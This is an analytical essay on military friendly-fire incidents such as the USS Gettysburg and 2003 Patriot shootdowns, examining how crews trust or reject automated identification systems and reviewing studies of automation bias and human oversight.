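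The cruiser's means of recognizing friendly aircraft were failing. Link 16, the radio network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 18:00 to shortly after 21:00. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had averaged eleven faults a day over the previous week, according to the watch log. Shukla adds that it failed five more times in the last five hours, and that the crew reset it each time without reporting the failures up the chain of command.

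As the last jets came back, the watch in the combat center changed, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When the two jets appeared on the cruiser's screens, the crew labeled them "unknown" and took them for anti-ship missiles.

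Shukla puts the detection of the two contacts at 23:23 and the first missile launch at 23:24, though other accounts put the launch a minute later. The captain ordered it in self-defense, and the second missile followed about 40 seconds after the first. The leading jet was then flying at 300 knots and descending through 2,000 feet, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier for landing. The helicopter was still close to the cruiser, and nobody had warned its pilots of the launch.

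A voice then said over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire on it.

The IFF faults mattered because they changed what a missing reply meant. In an invented example, an enemy missile never answers an IFF query, and a friendly jet fails to answer a working system 1% of the time. If the crew puts the chance of a missile at 5% before the query, silence raises it to 84%. If the system fails to register a friendly jet 20% of the time, silence raises it to only 21%. An operator who doesn't know about the faults will be far too confident that the contact is a missile. Two silent contacts would not be much better evidence than one, since a single fault could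 hide both replies.

### What the investigators established

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, including the condition of the equipment and the crew's limited proficiency, which they said he could have understood and mitigated. His decision was therefore a judgment failure in the sense used here. The investigators also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and his team could not help him regain it.

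Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. But they did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. In one finding, they attributed part of the error to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF system were working.

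The Navy's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), gives a narrower account. It attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion, and omits the faulty equipment. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Other ships presumably had the same problem without shooting at their own aircraft, so the fault alone can't explain the launch, but omitting it makes the crew's mistake seem harder to explain than it was.

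Responsibility also extended well above the captain. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

The investigators were much more tentative about stress and fatigue. They thought "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch team to understand what was happening. Business Insider, which reviewed the report before its release, writes that it noted crew fatigue as a possible factor. The firm finding about fatigue in the same set of investigations concerns a different accident in May 2025, when an arresting cable failed and another jet went into the sea. In that case, investigators wrote that tired sailors had cut corners on maintenance.

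### Which pressure mattered most

The captain was under real time pressure, even if the group as a whole had enough time. If the contacts had been missiles, he would have had very little time to stop them, and Fortune (2024) notes that Houthi fire had previously left sailors only seconds to decide. But the best opportunities to prevent the shootdown came earlier that evening. The crew could have reported the failing IFF system, and someone on the carrier could have made sure the cruiser's crew knew which jets were still in the air. Another thirty seconds at 23:24 would have helped only if somebody had used them to check something other than the IFF display, such as whether the contacts were flying like jets coming in to land.

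The evidence that stress contributed is circumstantial. The crew had been fighting off real missiles for hours and launched while its own helicopter was nearby, which fits Easterbrook's theory that stress narrows attention, in this case to the threat. But poor communication would produce the same oversight, and the investigators documented plenty of it. The earlier attacks also gave the crew good reason to expect another, whether or not anyone was frightened.

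Fatigue is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because some of the operators had only just come on duty. They may have slept badly, but they had not been watching their screens for hours. The captain may have been more tired than they were. The change of watch is meant to put rested people at the consoles, but it also removed operators who had seen the IFF system fail. Their replacements thought it was working.

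## When people follow or reject a machine's advice

The operators who came on watch aboard the Gettysburg trusted an IFF system that was failing. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare adviser believed his colleagues rather than a console that showed the airliner's correct altitude. Crews can rely on their machines too much or too little, and warning them against one mistake may encourage the other.

### Bias, aversion and justified reliance

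Automation bias covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong output. The captain of the patrol ship would make this error by shooting down a harmless drone because the screen labeled it "hostile". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. A lookout would make this error by relying on the ship's drone alarm and missing a drone it did not detect.

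Errors of omission usually lead to wrong restraint, but errors of commission can lead to either wrong restraint or wrong engagement, because software may label an attacker harmless or a harmless contact hostile.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found two kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. They missed events that the computer did not point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted the computer. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring.

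Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct output in favor of one's own judgment. Experimenters can count these rejections and how often people follow wrong advice, but neither count shows whether people relied on the machine too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. By that definition, following advice that proves wrong is not automation bias if the machine is usually right.

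A simple model shows when reliance is justified. Suppose hostile and harmless contacts are equally common, an operator identifies them correctly with probability p, and a machine does so with probability m. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

m(1 − p) / [m(1 − p) + p(1 − m)].

When the two disagree, the machine is more likely to be right whenever its accuracy, m, is greater than the operator's, p. If the operator is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%, the machine is right in 79% of their disagreements. An operator who always defers to the machine will still be wrong in the other 21%. An investigator who looked only at those errors would see automation bias in every one, though an operator who never deferred would be wrong in almost four times as many disagreements.

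The operator's accuracy on this particular contact matters more than their average accuracy. Someone with a clear view who is 95% sure should overrule the same machine, because the machine would be right in only 32% of such disagreements. The harm each error would cause matters too. If firing requires at least an 80% probability that the contact is hostile, for example, the operator who is 70% accurate should hold fire in any disagreement, even when the machine classifies the contact as hostile.

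*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The model also helps to explain this result. Checking a machine that is nearly always right is seldom worth the effort, so even sensible people would miss more of its errors. They may still make fewer mistakes overall. If a machine errs in 1% of cases and its users accept 80% of the errors, they make 0.8 wrong decisions per 100 cases. If it errs in 20% of cases and they accept 30% of the errors, they make six wrong decisions per 100.

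### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook and colleagues' task, which briefly shows participants enemy and ally symbols, tests what people do when a machine's advice is worthless but they cannot know this. In both experiments, participants gave an answer, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and then chose whether to launch a simulated missile. The robot disagreed in half of the 12 trials, regardless of whether the participant was right.

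The 135 participants in the first experiment were university students. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. When it agreed, they kept their identification in 98.8% of cases. Their first identifications were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed.

The second experiment had 423 participants, recruited online in the United States. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications and 66.7% of their decisions about killing. As in the first experiment, those who reversed had been less confident initially. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall this far because, if people are right 65% of the time, a robot that disagrees without regard to the truth will be wrong in about 65%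 of disagreements.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, people followed a life-sized humanoid in the room about as often as a projection of it. In the second, they reversed 67.9% of identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine without a human form did, and 65.1% when a machine only displayed its answer in a text box. The result therefore does not depend on a robot that talks or looks human, and the text box is the closest of the three to a warship's console.

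Participants also became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the robot agreed and they kept their answer. Its agreement was no more informative than its disagreement. A captain could likewise become too sure of a wrong identification because a worthless second opinion happened to match it.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and given how the robot worked, they are right. But participants may not have reasoned badly once they had assumed it was competent. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If those ratings had been right, an unsure participant would have been wise to defer to the robot. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but it had also falsely claimed that its programming let it process such images.

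The researchers suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult in 12 trials without feedback. If people were right 65% of the time and a robot was right 90% of the time, they would have disagreed in 38% of trials, or four or five out of 12, compared with six for the actual robot.

In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse an identification of an ally than of an enemy, so the robot's bad advice could more easily dissuade them from killing than persuade them to kill. This happened even though the researchers had told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. If crews behave similarly, a machine with no bias toward either identification would more readily cause them to hold fire wrongly than to fire wrongly.

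The 58% and 67% are not estimates of error rates for real crews. Holbrook and colleagues write that they did not intend the task to model military target identification, and the participants had no relevant training. The participants also never received advice from a person, so the experiments cannot show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

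Horowitz and Kahn compared advice from machines with advice from people. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's by checking features of its wings and tail.

Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. Ten timed rounds followed. In most of these, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" offered an identification after the participant had answered, and the participant could then switch. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing both.

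Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the robot experiments, because the denominators differ. Advice that is right half the time will contradict the first answer in about half of all rounds, so if people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

People relied more on advice when they had more reason to doubt themselves. Those who had failed every practice round switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The typical participant had good reason to want help, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing.

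The description of the adviser had a smaller effect. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. People switched most often for a well-tested human, but if the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it in one index. Their main finding is that the predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

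This is hard to confirm because their measure counts switches from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. The advice was right only half the time, so a participant who knew that would have had no reason to switch. By that standard, the people who knew least about AI did better than those who knew a little. A separate result supports the researchers' view more directly. Among people with low practice scores, accuracy in judging when to switch rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

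In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds in which an AI gave the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analyzed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
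| Did not switch to follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice, given that it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are misleading because their denominators seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right, so nobody could have followed a wrong suggestion. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of their rounds, which makes about 520 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 reported. The bottom row comes from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues restricted to rounds with wrong advice, so it is a better guide to how often people followed such advice. Cadets still did so less than half as often as civilians.

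Kahn and colleagues classify the rounds in the third row as algorithm aversion, but most of them probably were not. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, the cadets declined to switch in nearly nine out of ten of the rounds in which it was right. They are unlikely to have rejected that much good advice. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer with this measure. The similar figures for cadets and civilians are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

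The finding about wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed help less. Suppose everyone thought the AI was right 80% of the time. By the formula above, a typical civilian should have expected it to be right in 79% of disagreements, but a typical cadet in only 54%. So the two groups could have behaved very differently while following the same sensible rule.

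Skill may not fully explain the gap, because it remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and the groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years before the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did received a small amount of course credit. The gap is consistent with a benefit from military education, but this comparison can't separate that benefit from the effects of the other differences.

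The cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, while the comparable civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It would be well calibrated outside the laboratory, where testing usually gives some information about accuracy, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description.

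Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, because participants could not verify the answer. This made the errors easier to interpret, but it removed the rounds that most resembled an ambiguous contact. The study provides little evidence about whether cadets would resist wrong advice when they could not check it. It also did not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

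### Aids that recognize friends

Combat identification aids are meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) distinguishes two types. Blue-force tracking shows where friendly units are, while an IFF aid queries whatever the soldier is aiming at.

As on the Gettysburg, a missing reply does not prove that the target is an enemy. The soldier has to consider it together with what he or she can see, and how much weight to give the missing reply depends on how often silent targets are hostile.

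Suppose that soldiers can tell friends from enemies by eye with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, and that the two errors are equally bad. If half of all silent targets are hostile, soldiers make the fewest errors by firing on 23% of the silent friends and sparing 23% of the enemies. If 80% are hostile, they should fire on weaker evidence, even though they will then fire on 57% of the silent friends and spare only 5% of the enemies. Soldiers who don't know how reliable the aid is can't tell how much evidence to require before firing. Even those who use it perfectly may shoot most of the friends whose transponders have failed.

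Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether telling people how reliable an aid is helps them rely on it appropriately. They had 24 participants do a simulated identification task with and without an aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far participants shifted their readiness to shoot. This is a better measure than counting how often people followed wrong advice, because it compares what participants did with what the aid's accuracy justified. Those who were told the reliability adjusted more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves.

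Justin Hollands later described a related result to a journalist for Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot?* Participants used an aid that detected targets automatically and could be biased toward one kind of identification. They detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. Those who knew the direction of the bias were more likely to show the same bias, which helps only if it suits the situation.

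Mary Dzindolet and colleagues examined overreliance and underreliance together in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001). Students searched photographs of terrain for camouflaged soldiers, with or without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Overreliance was more common than underreliance at every level of accuracy.

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) found that students initially considered an automated aid trustworthy, but distrusted even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Explaining a machine's failures may therefore overcome algorithm aversion but also lead to automation bias.

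### What officers say they would trust

Most of these participants were civilians or students, but Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has surveyed senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, which randomly varies several features of an imaginary system to estimate how much each one affects trust. Lushenko's *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute) describes nine such features, covering how a military uses AI, the results, and who oversees its use.

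The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control over it and when it was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

His results do show that senior officers don't approve of uncritical deference when they have time to think. However, he asked them about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, and he measured attitudes rather than behavior. An officer could sincerely want human control and still accept a "hostile" label with thirty seconds left. General attitudes may not predict such choices. In Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, trust in AI had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice.

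### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because researchers count differently. Following wrong advice looks rare as a share of all rounds, more common as a share of rounds with wrong advice, and very common as a share of disagreements with the machine, even though the same behavior could produce all three figures.

The tasks also gave people different chances to check the advice. In the robot experiments, the symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants had only a shaky memory to rely on. In the easier airplane rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide, and someone who had noticed the tail's shape had a reason to resist wrong advice. A captain's situation is closer to the airplane task if a camera is working, and closer to the robot task if the captain must rely on the memory of a brief radar contact.

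Feedback may be just as important. The airplane participants learned from practice how good they were, and the better ones relied less on advice. But nobody told them how often the adviser was right, so they could not compare its performance with their own. Dzindolet's students saw the aid's mistakes and then relied on it too little. People tend to notice a machine's mistakes but may overlook its ordinary successes, and they need to know about both to judge its reliability.

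Telling people how reliable an aid is could replace some of this experience. Wang and his colleagues gave participants an accurate figure for the aid they were using, which improved their decisions. The airplane participants got no figure, only the phrase "extensive testing and training," which did not reflect how accurate the advice was. A crew at sea may have a figure that was true on a test range but may not hold for the contacts it is now meeting.

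Military training is the most difficult of these explanations to assess, because the cadets differed from the civilians in skill and knowledge as well.

### What ambiguity does to reliance

People who were less certain deferred to advice more often, both in the robot experiments and among participants in the airplane study who had poor practice scores. Ambiguity should therefore increase reliance on machines by making people less sure of themselves. It should also reduce algorithm aversion, since someone with no firm opinion has little reason to reject a machine's advice.

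The size of the effect is less certain. The most direct comparison is between the harder and easier airplane rounds, because the same people played both. Horowitz and Kahn found that switching rose in the harder rounds by only 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 after human advice. Ambiguity may not explain all of this increase. The harder rounds combined hidden features with less time (seven seconds instead of ten) and always came last, when participants may have been tired or used to taking advice. Switching also rose with a human adviser, which suggests that uncertain people want help in general rather than from machines in particular.

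Greater reliance is justified if the machine handles the ambiguity better than the person does. If an operator is only 55% sure what a contact is, and the machine is right about such contacts 90% of the time, the machine will be right in 88% of their disagreements, so the operator should usually follow it. But if the machine lacks the same information and has to guess, it will be right in only 45% of their disagreements. An operator who still believes the 90% figure will then defer to it with great confidence and do slightly worse than by keeping the first answer.

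The machine might well be better at recognizing the approaching drone's model, and its developers can measure that ability by testing it on drones they have already identified. They would struggle to measure how well it judges the drone's purpose, because crews often never learn whether a "hostile" label was right.

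## How well people check what an automated system proposes

A crew that seldom learns whether a machine's "hostile" labels were right has to check each one. Armed forces often rely on such checks to catch the machine's mistakes, but witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

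### What a useful check needs

To catch a machine's mistake, a person needs information that does not contain the same error, time to consult it, the skill to interpret it and the authority to refuse the proposal. Someone who lacks any one of these will tend to approve right and wrong proposals alike.

Independent information is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors that are detectable from the available information. If all 10 are detectable, 2 get through. If 5 of the 10 come from an outdated database that the reviewer also uses, the reviewer can't detect those 5, so 6 get through in total. Adding a second reviewer who uses the same database only reduces this to about 5.

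According to Scharre, to control an autonomous system effectively, operators must be able to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and correct it in time. Keeping a person in the loop helps with correction because the machine stops and waits, which Scharre calls a natural fail-safe. This fail-safe works only if the person can tell a bad proposal from a good one. In 2003, for example, an American operator approved the launch that destroyed a British jet.

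Designers settle some of these conditions, such as what a display can show, long before a crew sees the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. But commanders still choose how crews train, which mode they use and whom they can call for a second opinion, and all three mattered in 2003.

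### Why supervising can be harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. Operators then get little practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine work. And if engineers brought in the computer because it decides faster than a person, the person can't check each decision in real time. The most reliable systems may therefore need the best-trained crews, since their crews learn least from everyday work.

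Complacency, which means checking a machine less than its reliability justifies, makes this worse. It usually develops after a long time without trouble. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Occasional checks may be enough for a very reliable machine, so the term fits best where people had evidence of faults and did not act on it.

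Even an attentive supervisor may understand the situation less well than someone doing the work. Mica Endsley's standard definition of situation awareness covers noticing what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. In 1995 she and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system that took over varying shares of the decision. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and those with the poorest grasp of the situation were slowest. People who kept some control were less affected. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people were passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out.

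In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off across 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to lower workload, but it reduced people's situation awareness and made them worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analyzing information. On a warship, the risk would therefore be greater with a console that recommends firing on a contact than with one that only labels it.

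These findings support giving operators something to do besides watch. They don't show that less automation is safer overall, because if failures are rare, the gains from automation in routine work may outweigh the losses when it fails. They also concern machines that fail and leave the person to take over, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had a machine that seemed to be working.

### How Patriot came to run automatically

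John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). It traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles that the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle once someone had authorized it to start. That suited defense against a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where few friendly objects were likely to be in the way, but Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft.

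Early studies, including Hawley's, found that Patriot's software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the system entered service, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accident, and the Army became convinced that the system worked.

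In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned of coming problems with the Patriot air defense system, but the Army cut operators' training and put less experienced people at the consoles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft. Engineers did not fully fix the fault, and the people who trained the operators were never told about it. Crews could therefore continue to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army was more complacent than the crews, since it had the test results.

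### The British Tornado

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed him and his navigator.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew had reason to think it was the target. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

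The software compared the aircraft's flight with criteria based on many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. These criteria were so broad that a jet descending toward its base met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew's main check was an IFF query, which got no reply. But the software also used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a crew that took it as confirmation of the software's label was counting the same fact twice.

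The Tornado's encrypted IFF had worked when ground staff tested it before the engines started. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft sent no reply because its IFF had since failed, probably from a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the airmen did not know that theirs had failed. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might have helped, although a power failure could have disabled both modes.

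Better information existed, but the crew could not easily get it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The crew also had no direct view of the wider air picture, which might have allowed someone to recognize the aircraft as a returning British jet.

The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous against a real missile, and the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but not false alarms.

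The two countries' investigators explained the accident differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry listed both the transponder and the rules of engagement among eight contributing factors. The British account is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail, and a safe procedure has to allow for that.

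The engagement was a mistake, but on this evidence the crew's decision was not clearly a failure of judgment. The crew did the check it had been taught, using the information it had. The serious errors were in the data, because the criteria were too broad and the air picture was missing, and in the orders and training, which made a minute's delay seem reckless.

### The American F-16

A day later, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported damage to the radar but no American casualties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, says those who fired believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

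The F-16's American pilot hit a Patriot battery with an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon that the other battery's crew thought they had seen the night before.

The pilot was in a similar position to the Tornado's attackers. A radar lock was a real sign of danger, and waiting for more evidence could have been fatal. A person at the controls can make much the same mistake as Patriot's software, for much the same reason. A reliable map of friendly batteries would have been the obvious independent check, but the public accounts do not show what the pilot knew about the battery's position. The Defense Science Board also warns that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

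### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but used a switch designed for another purpose to put the launchers on standby. This in effect put a person back in the loop, because nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready.

On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. There are two accounts of what happened next. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's account, in which one battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command center, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command center ordered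 two missiles launched. The missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar had caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command center, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar seeker found no ballistic missile where it had been sent to look, but it detected the F/A-18.

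Central Command describes a misidentified aircraft and a deliberate launch, while Hawley describes a false track and an order that the officer did not realize was an order to fire. Hawley had access to the Army's inquiry and spoke to people who had worked on it, and he explains how trained operators could take a jet for a much faster missile, which the Central Command summary does not. But he was writing from memory more than a decade later, and his account doesn't rule out that the reports from the batteries reinforced one another.

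Agreement among the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a crew puts the chance of a missile at 1%, and one battery's report multiplies the odds by 50, raising the chance to 34%. A second, independent report would raise it to 96%. But if the same interference or software fault produced both reports, the chance stays at 34%. Operators at three consoles could each behave sensibly and still be far too sure, unless somebody asked why the reports agreed.

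Where the mistake lay depends on which account is right. In Central Command's account, people checked the identification, but not independently. In Hawley's, the data were false, and the officer's order caused the machine to launch when he had not decided to fire, which makes it hard to call the launch a decision to use force.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch, when a crew can still abort the missile. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

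### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot crews in Iraq engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did too, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews that examined each track at length might have let a missile through, and commanders feared that the missiles might carry chemical warheads.

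But those nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two wrong launches would be less than one per million. The true number of chances was lower, though the Board also puts it in the millions. The error rate per engagement was far higher, since two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

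The Board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Patriot, Aegis ships and radar planes did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

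The Army's board of inquiry criticized training more harshly. Hawley reports that the board said Patriot culture emphasized "trusting the system without question" and that drills taught crews routines rather than judgment. This helps reconcile two accounts of the operators in the Tornado case. FlightGlobal calls them newly trained and the British inquiry says they were fully trained, but both can be true if full training was undemanding.

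After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless it approved the specific engagement. That made another friendly-fire accident unlikely, but it created a high risk that a battery might not get permission before a ballistic missile landed. Hawley writes that the restriction took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The lack of harm afterwards doesn't show that the restriction was worth that risk.

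### Aegis crews and Patriot crews

Aegis and Patriot have similar manual and automatic modes, but the Navy and the Army used them differently, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. That gives the Navy more people who might notice an error, unless they all rely on the same report, as the watch on the Vincennes largely did.

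Navy training also encouraged crews to doubt their equipment. A 1991 manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and tells crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply, a check that does not depend on IFF. But the manual adds that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew short of time would therefore treat a missing reply as decisive, despite having been taught to doubt IFF. The Gettysburg's crew came close to doing this 33 years later.

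A preference for human decisions does not by itself make a crew less likely to fire, because the outcome still depends on what the person making the final identification assumes when the evidence is inconclusive.

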